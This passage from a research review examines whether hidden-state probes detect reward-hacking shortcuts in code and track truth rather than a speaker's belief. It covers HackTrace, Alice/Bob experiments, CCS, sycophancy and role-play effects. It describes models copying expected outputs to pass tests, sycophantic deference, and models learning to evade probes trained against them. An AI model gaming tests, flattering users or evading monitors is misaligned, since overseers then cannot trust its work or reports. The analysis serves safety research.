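When Jiang and colleagues removed this permission, the rate of shortcuts with read-only tests fell from 22% to 0.9%. With editable tests it stayed at 19.5%, so being able to edit the tests was enough for shortcuts to occur without the permission. The detectors still worked without retraining, with AUROCs from 0.96 to 1.00, so they don't rely only on the permission in the prompt. However, only 37 shortcuts remained in the read-only setting.

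GPT-5.4 assigned most of the labels, judging 136,900 of the attempts after reading the files and the test results. A simple rule marked the rest as honest. The attempt label is therefore close to a belief label that records GPT-5.4's belief. The judgements seem reliable, since Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.9% of an earlier collection, and a human annotator with help from a language model agreed with 97.0% of 305 final labels. But GPT-5.4 also received a comparison of the old and new test files, and some of the 22 file features come from that comparison. This overlap may make the detector that uses those features look more accurate than it is.

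More fundamentally, the attempt label describes something visible in the text. When the model copies an expected output into its solution, the hidden states at those tokens reflect the tokens themselves, so a probe can predict the label by detecting what the model is writing, without information about whether the program is correct.

The success label separates attempted shortcuts from successful ones. With editable tests, Jiang and colleagues found that hidden-state detectors trained on attempts scored only 0.72 to 0.75 on successful shortcuts. Detectors trained on successful shortcuts scored 0.97 to 0.99 on those but only 0.30 to 0.65 on attempts. These figures need caution because the test data contain 333 successes, 80% of them from three problems. Still, a high score on attempts clearly doesn't carry over to detecting fake passes.

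The study comes closest to comparing real and fake positives in the read-only setting. Among attempts that passed the visible tests, MultiMax ranked shortcuts above honest solutions with an AUROC of 0.993. But an honest solution can pass the visible tests and still be wrong. In versions of Qwen3-8B that Jiang and colleagues trained further on these problems, between 29% and 45% of honest solutions that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones, depending on the training. A perfect shortcut detector would have accepted all of these faulty programs.

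The detectors also transferred unevenly. Those trained without any examples of test tampering scored between 0.76 and 0.82 on it. On a different set of programming tasks, with a trap that invites shortcuts, MultiMax fell to 0.634, while a similar detector that weights the tokens differently reached 0.917. That gap would be hard to explain if both had learned a general property such as "this solution evades the task".

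### Whether a probe adds anything to checking the output

The file features in HackTrace point to a wider objection. Researchers study probes on code because they can run the code, but being able to run it also makes the probe unnecessary.

A small arithmetic experiment from July 2026 illustrates the objection. The experimenter trained a model with half a billion parameters to evaluate sums from left to right, and deliberately made the reward program also accept the result of treating every minus sign as a plus. For 20 − 5 + 3, it accepted both 18, the right answer, and 28. The model never found this loophole by itself. After the experimenter put the wrong number in the prompt as a hint and gave an example of copying it, the model learned to copy it within about five training steps, and its true accuracy fell from 64% to zero.

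A linear probe on the hidden states separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. A program that compared the answer with the hint was right every time. The size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, since adding everything up usually produces a larger number. The probe scored 0.565 before the model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful.

The experimenter then tried to produce a better-disguised shortcut by rewarding only answers that showed their working. The model learned to do the arithmetic rather than fake the working, and its accuracy rose from 78% to 91%. A probe would have been most useful for detecting a hidden shortcut, but none appeared. These results come from single training runs of one small model, and larger models may well learn shortcuts that this one did not.

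HackTrace also offers some support for the objection. With read-only tests, Qwen3-8B had an AUROC of 0.995 when Jiang and colleagues asked it to judge the text, almost the same as the MultiMax probe's 0.997. The probe's practical advantages there are that it is faster, taking about 3 milliseconds instead of 36, and that it works earlier. Its AUROC was already 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's last answer, before there were complete files to inspect.

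Researchers test a probe on checkable tasks, but an overseer would need it for tasks whose outcomes cannot be checked. This is the best reply to the objection that a direct check beats the probe on the test task. Roger and colleagues hide the true labels from their detection methods and use them only to score the results. Nobody could compute those scores if the outcomes could not be checked.

This reply depends on the probe working on tasks without an answer key, and a high score alone is weak evidence that it will. A probe that recognises copied numbers is useless when the shortcut is something else, and MultiMax lost most of its accuracy when the tasks changed. The test cases should also be hard to sort just by reading the text. For the diamond programs, a researcher could train an ordinary text classifier on the same trusted and inconsistent programs that the evidence probe uses. If the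 classifier separated real from fake positives just as well, there would be little reason to think that the probe relied on anything the model computed about the vault.

Even a probe that passes such tests can become unreliable if developers train the model against it, because the model may learn to evade the probe without stopping the behaviour.

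## Telling the truth from a named speaker's belief

The beliefs of a character in a prompt are easier to study than reviewers' beliefs about a program, because reviewers have to be asked. The researcher decides what the character believes and can change it without changing the facts, as in the story where a coworker swaps the barista's milk. Most experiments of this kind use arithmetic, general knowledge or film reviews rather than programs. In the arithmetic experiments, a computer can calculate both the correct answer and the character's wrong answer, so the labels depend on human judgement no more than a program's output does.

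### Alice and Bob

Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, the prompt gives a sum followed by one of the names, and the model replies "True" or "False". Bob adds one to the first digit of every correct result, so he takes 36 + 27 to be 73 instead of 63.

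| Statement | Truth label | Model's answer for Alice | Model's answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 27 = 63 | true | true | false |
| 36 + 27 = 73 | false | false | true |
| 36 + 27 = 65 | false | false | false |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on such statements with Alice's name attached. The label for 36 + 27 = 73 is "false", so a probe that fits the labels has not learned Bob's rule. But because Alice accepts all correct sums and no others, the probe may have learned either whether the sum is correct or whether the named speaker would accept it. The researcher can distinguish these by testing the probe on the same statements with Bob's name attached. A truth-tracking probe still scores 36 + 27 = 63 above 36 + 27 = 73, while a probe for the named speaker's belief scores 36 + 27 = 73 higher.

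Mallen and colleagues built twelve tasks like this. Five are arithmetic (addition, subtraction, multiplication, squaring, and addition modulo 113), and a short program calculates both speakers' answers. The other seven concern cities, book authors, science passages, the sentiment of reviews, and whether one sentence implies another. Their correct answers come from databases or human annotators. Bob's errors there also follow simple rules. For example, he puts a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, so he counts Sydney as northern but not New York. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately for each task, which produced 96 fine-tuned models.

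The study compared seven linear probing methods. Three read the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The other four read the hidden states at the answers in a *contrast pair*, which is two copies of the prompt that end in opposite answers. Two of these four train without truth labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for probabilities that add up to one across each pair. Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) finds the direction along which the differences between the two copies vary most. Both still need a few labels to decide which end of the direction means "true".

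The main measure is the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on Alice's answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUROC, against the truth, of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The table shows the average share of the gap between floor and ceiling that each method recovered when Mallen and colleagues trained it on Alice's prompts and tested it on Bob's. For the last column, they trained on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on the hardest quarter. For addition, difficulty means the size of the smaller number.

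| Method | All questions | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference of means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| CRC | 66% | 54% |

When probes were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones, the best method had an AUROC of 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The probes therefore mostly tracked the truth even though the model was answering as Bob. In late layers, however, some probes followed the model's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer at which a probe did nearly as well on Alice's questions as at its best layer. Choosing a layer this way requires no labels from Bob's prompts.

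Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts and tested on Alice's prompts did not switch to following the model's output either. This suggests that the model keeps some representation of Bob's answer while it answers as Alice. If so, the hidden states contain both the truth and a false belief, and the labels largely determine which one a probe finds.

#### How far the result carries

Bob's arithmetic errors are an unusually easy case. To work out that Bob expects 73, the model more or less has to work out 63 first, so the truth is a step on the way to the false answer. A reviewer who overlooks an overflow doesn't start from the right answer and alter it. However, Bob's rule about hemispheres can be applied without knowing the truth, and the best method still recovered 92% of the gap from easy to hard questions on that task. The prompts ask whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the Northern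 hemisphere, so the model answers correctly by reporting his belief, and the probe could still detect which hemisphere the city is really in.

The fine-tuning is a more serious limitation. Each model was trained to give the right answer whenever it read Alice's name, so training rewarded it for keeping track of the truth. Training only on reviewers' verdicts would not reward this. Mallen and colleagues raise a related possibility, which they did not test, that a model might never track the truth but give wrong answers only to questions nobody can check.

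They suggest applying the method to code by training a classifier on cases where people are sure whether a program has a security fault, then using it where the model has learned to write insecure code. They did not try this, and no study seems to have given a named speaker false beliefs about programs and then probed for both the belief and the truth. The closest work is by Campos and colleagues, who separated a program's correctness from the model's own verdict on it. A direct test would be easy to build. Alice could judge programs by the full test suite, and Bob could approve any program that passes the two simplest tests, which is the rule that predicted students' verdicts in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. A computer could produce both sets of labels, and the model could learn Bob's rule without first finding the fault.

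### Searching for truth without labels

CCS comes from Burns and colleagues, who wanted to avoid human labels because people may be wrong. They reasoned that whatever a model knows should at least be consistent. If x⁺ is a question answered "yes" and x⁻ is the same question answered "no", a probe should give the two texts probabilities that add up to one. CCS trains a probe to minimise the sum, over all questions, of

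[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this condition cannot single out truth. For any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can assign p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the CCS loss are then zero for every question, the lowest possible loss. The proof shows that such a probe exists but not that training would find it, so they also ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

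In one experiment, the model was asked to classify a film review as positive or negative. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. Probes trained with CCS on the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla predicted Alice's opinion accurately but predicted the review's sentiment poorly. Two other methods that use no labels did the same. Logistic regression trained on correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so the hidden states did contain that information.

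In a subtler version, the prompt includes examples of Alice sorting texts by topic and an explanation that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. It doesn't include her answer to the question at hand. On new texts about companies, almost half the CCS probes predicted her wrong answer, while the rest mostly gave the right one. The probes differed only in their random starting values.

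These results do not establish that the probes found a representation of Alice's belief. As Farquhar and colleagues point out, when Alice's opinion is in the prompt, a probe can predict it just by detecting which of the words "positive" and "negative" occurs twice. This explanation applies less easily to the experiment without a stated opinion, but that experiment's results have been harder to reproduce.

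#### Removing the distraction

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Standard CCS subtracts the average hidden state of all the "positive" copies from each one, and does the same for the "negative" copies. If Alice's opinions are random, half the "positive" copies agree with her and half don't, so the difference between agreeing and disagreeing remains after the subtraction. Cluster normalisation first groups the prompts by their most prominent features, which ideally sorts them by Alice's opinion. In the group where she says "positive", every "positive" copy agrees with her, so subtracting the group's average removes the agreement. The difference between true and false copies remains, because her random opinions are right only half the time.

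In the experiment with stated opinions, this raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 56% to 77%, but that of CRC only from 68% to 69%. Only a few of the original CCS probes had learned Alice's opinion, a weaker effect than Farquhar and colleagues reported, though stronger in some other models. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried.

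The method would be less useful for realistic beliefs, which are usually right. If Alice were right about 90% of the reviews, most "positive" copies in her "positive" group would also be true, and subtracting the average would remove 64% of the variance that truth contributes. Laurito and colleagues say that cluster normalisation does not distinguish what a model knows from what a character it simulates knows. In another of their tests, on factual claims, CCS was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 76% accurate with one that introduced a careful Professor Smith. Cluster normalisation left that difference almost unchanged.

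Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency conditions to fail too, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. A reviewer who thinks that integers never overflow will approve the faulty binary search, predict that it works on a list of two billion items, and reject any claim that it needs repair. These beliefs are consistent with each other, but running the program can refute the prediction. Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features would pass a consistency test, so a researcher could go through them and identify the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect many to pass, because representing the beliefs of many groups and individuals helps a model predict text from the internet.

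### Truth directions change with the surrounding text

A probe trained on correct labels may still respond to claims elsewhere in the prompt. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this with school science questions, including one about when New York has its shortest period of daylight. Before the answer, the prompt may include a related statement, such as "December is during the winter for New York", labelled correct or incorrect.

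A difference-of-means probe for Llama-2-7B, trained on answers without a premise, assigned those answers an average probability of 0.49. Adding a supporting premise raised the average to 0.71, and adding a contradicting premise lowered it to 0.31. These changes may be reasonable, since a premise can be evidence. But replacing the premise's words with random letters still changed the probability about 0.7 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise changed it about 0.8 times as much. Training the probe on prompts with premises reduced these ratios to about 0.5 and 0.6.

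Schouten and colleagues also moved a premise's hidden state towards "false" along the truth direction. The probe's probability for answers the premise supported then fell by up to ten percentage points. The direction therefore has some role in how the model combines statements, but the researchers caution against treating the probe's output as the model's belief, because irrelevant text affects that output so much.

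The same could happen with code. A comment that reads "all tests pass" doesn't change what the function below it does, but it might raise a probe's score. A researcher could check for this by scoring each program with a true comment, a false one, an irrelevant one and no comment.

#### Conversations that reverse the direction

Larger shifts occur when the model takes on a role. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on factual yes/no questions, using Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. On new science questions, the probe now scored false answers above true ones.

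One explanation is that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with labels that still followed the facts. The new probe's scores for general science questions stayed fairly stable during other conversations. But its scores for questions about chakras reversed during a role-play about their spiritual power. The same happened in a conversation about whether the model was conscious, though the true answers there are more open to dispute. In a scripted argument between two AI models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth.

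Replaying a conversation scripted by another model had a similar effect to having the model write the conversation itself. A science-fiction story that the prompt clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. In the replayed conversations, the representation of "factual" appears to follow what is true for the speaker whose part the model is playing. A probe that still works under one way of reversing answers can fail under another.

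### A user's belief

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested truth probes on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. They asked Llama-3.3-70B science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a profile of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. The probes had to distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own.

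Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic, fiction or ethics worked well on the other four kinds of statement but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on sycophancy. The sycophancy label records whether the model abandoned its first answer, which may have been wrong, so even a perfect truth probe might not do well.

A second dataset separates truth from expectation more directly. The prompt asks the model to play a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements. Ying and colleagues count true statements as lies because they violate that expectation. A probe that tracked only truth should score near 0, and one that tracked only the user's expectation should score near 1. The probes again scored around 0.55, so they tracked neither.

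A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, so some direction separates honest from dishonest cases across all these settings, but training on ordinary truths does not find it. Probes trained on four types of ordinary truth did worse on sycophancy after developers had trained the 70-billion-parameter model as a chat assistant, scoring 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version.

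Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, offer a reason why a user's belief might be hard to isolate. They found that the internal components behind deference to users also help the model revise its answers in response to other sources. A user's statement expresses a belief but is also evidence, and a model that treats it as evidence may come to represent the claim itself as more likely. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that the output of a probe fitted on the first exchange of a dialogue, and then left unchanged, moved with the answer that Qwen2.5-7B kept after the user spoke again.

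### From questions people can check to questions they cannot

The argument for using a probe on questions that nobody can check is that if it follows the truth on programs, including those that people misjudge, it should follow the truth there too. This inference needs three premises:

- The model represents truth in the same way for both kinds of question.
- The representation stays legible, meaning that the same probe can still read it.
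- People's errors do not change in kind between the checkable questions and the others.

The last premise is necessary because a probe that passes a test on cases where the speaker's belief differs from the truth might still track what a better-informed person believes, and that person would make mistakes on harder questions.

#### Is it the same representation?

The best evidence of transfer from computed to ordinary truths comes from probes that Marks and Tegmark trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their accuracy with that of a classifier that uses only the wording. On statements about the meaning of Spanish words, the probes were 97% accurate in both a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model, while the wording-only classifier was 49% accurate. But a probe trained only on "larger than" was 7% accurate on "smaller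 than" in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one. People also rarely get the Spanish statements wrong, so the successful transfer does not show whether the probes track truth or belief.

Lu tested cases where the labels conflict. Besides transferring directions between mathematics and films, Lu applied them to multiple-choice exam questions and to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In all 16 comparisons, the correctness direction had an AUROC below 0.5 and the direction for the model's own judgement had one above 0.5. This counts against the premise, at least for the kind of direction a researcher would naturally build, but the four models were small and other directions might do better.

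Training on several subjects often helps. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), probes fitted only on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets. Adding other datasets to the training raised the scores of three of the models by 23 to 42 percentage points on two of those datasets. But if the added data include labelled examples of the target subject, the gain shows only that a shared direction exists, and there are no such examples for questions that nobody can check. The fairer test leaves the target subject out of training. In such a test, probes that Ying and colleagues trained on four types of truth reached only 0.62 on sycophancy.

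No study seems to have tested whether probes transfer between the correctness of code and the truth of ordinary sentences. Campos and colleagues found that even within code, probes for whether a model's verdict is right did not transfer reliably between benchmarks. Correctness also differs in meaning from truth, since a program is correct relative to a specification while a sentence is true or false as it stands. A researcher could bridge this difference by training a probe on sentences about execution, such as "This program prints 5 when the input is 2", and labeling them by running the program. The researcher could then test the probe on ordinary facts that people often get wrong.

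#### Does it stay legible?

A probe can still identify the truth on harder questions. The easy-to-hard transfer from Alice to Bob supports this, and so does a study of questions that models usually fail. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 facts, such as who wrote a book or whom somebody married, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. A linear classifier on the hidden states ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the model's output probabilities did. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for the Llama model to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

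Gekhman and colleagues trained the classifier on questions about the same four relations, so its success doesn't show that it would work on a new subject. People could also check the answers to the hard questions in Mallen and colleagues' experiment, since anyone can add two four-digit numbers with a calculator.

The failures above come from changes of context more than from difficulty. A role-play reversed the probe's scores in work by Lampinen and colleagues, and random letters shifted them in work by Schouten and colleagues. An overseer who wants a verdict on a very large program would probably apply the probe late in a long session, after the model has written plans, comments and claims about its own work. A probe trained on short, isolated functions has not been tested under those conditions. Repeating some checkable programs at intervals would at least show whether the probe still worked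 on them. These programs would have to concern the same task, because the conversations that reversed the scores for statements about their own subject left the scores for general facts stable.

#### Does human error stay the same in kind?

The experiments provide the least evidence on whether a probe can tell the truth from a named speaker's belief. Bob makes the same mistake on hard sums as on easy ones because the researchers defined his mistake that way. Real code reviewers make mistakes for different reasons. They misread an increment on a short line, overlook an overflow because they never consider a list long enough to cause one, and approve the misuse of a library they don't know. A probe that computes what the line does could avoid the first mistake and still make the other two.

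Training a model can also change which errors people make when they review its work. After Wen and colleagues trained their model to satisfy simple tests, its faulty programs often passed the student reviewers' own tests. A probe validated on the students' mistakes about programs from before this training would then have been applied to a different kind of mistake, even though the programming problems and reviewers were the same.

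A researcher can partly test this premise by leaving one kind of error out of the probe's training data and testing the probe on it. For example, they could train the probe on programs that people misread, then test it on programs that are faulty because of a fact about the programming language that most reviewers don't know. If the probe succeeded, that would be some evidence that it doesn't depend on one kind of human mistake. But a researcher can only leave out kinds of error that somebody has already recognised. Before anyone noticed the overflow in binary search, a test set would have labelled the program correct.
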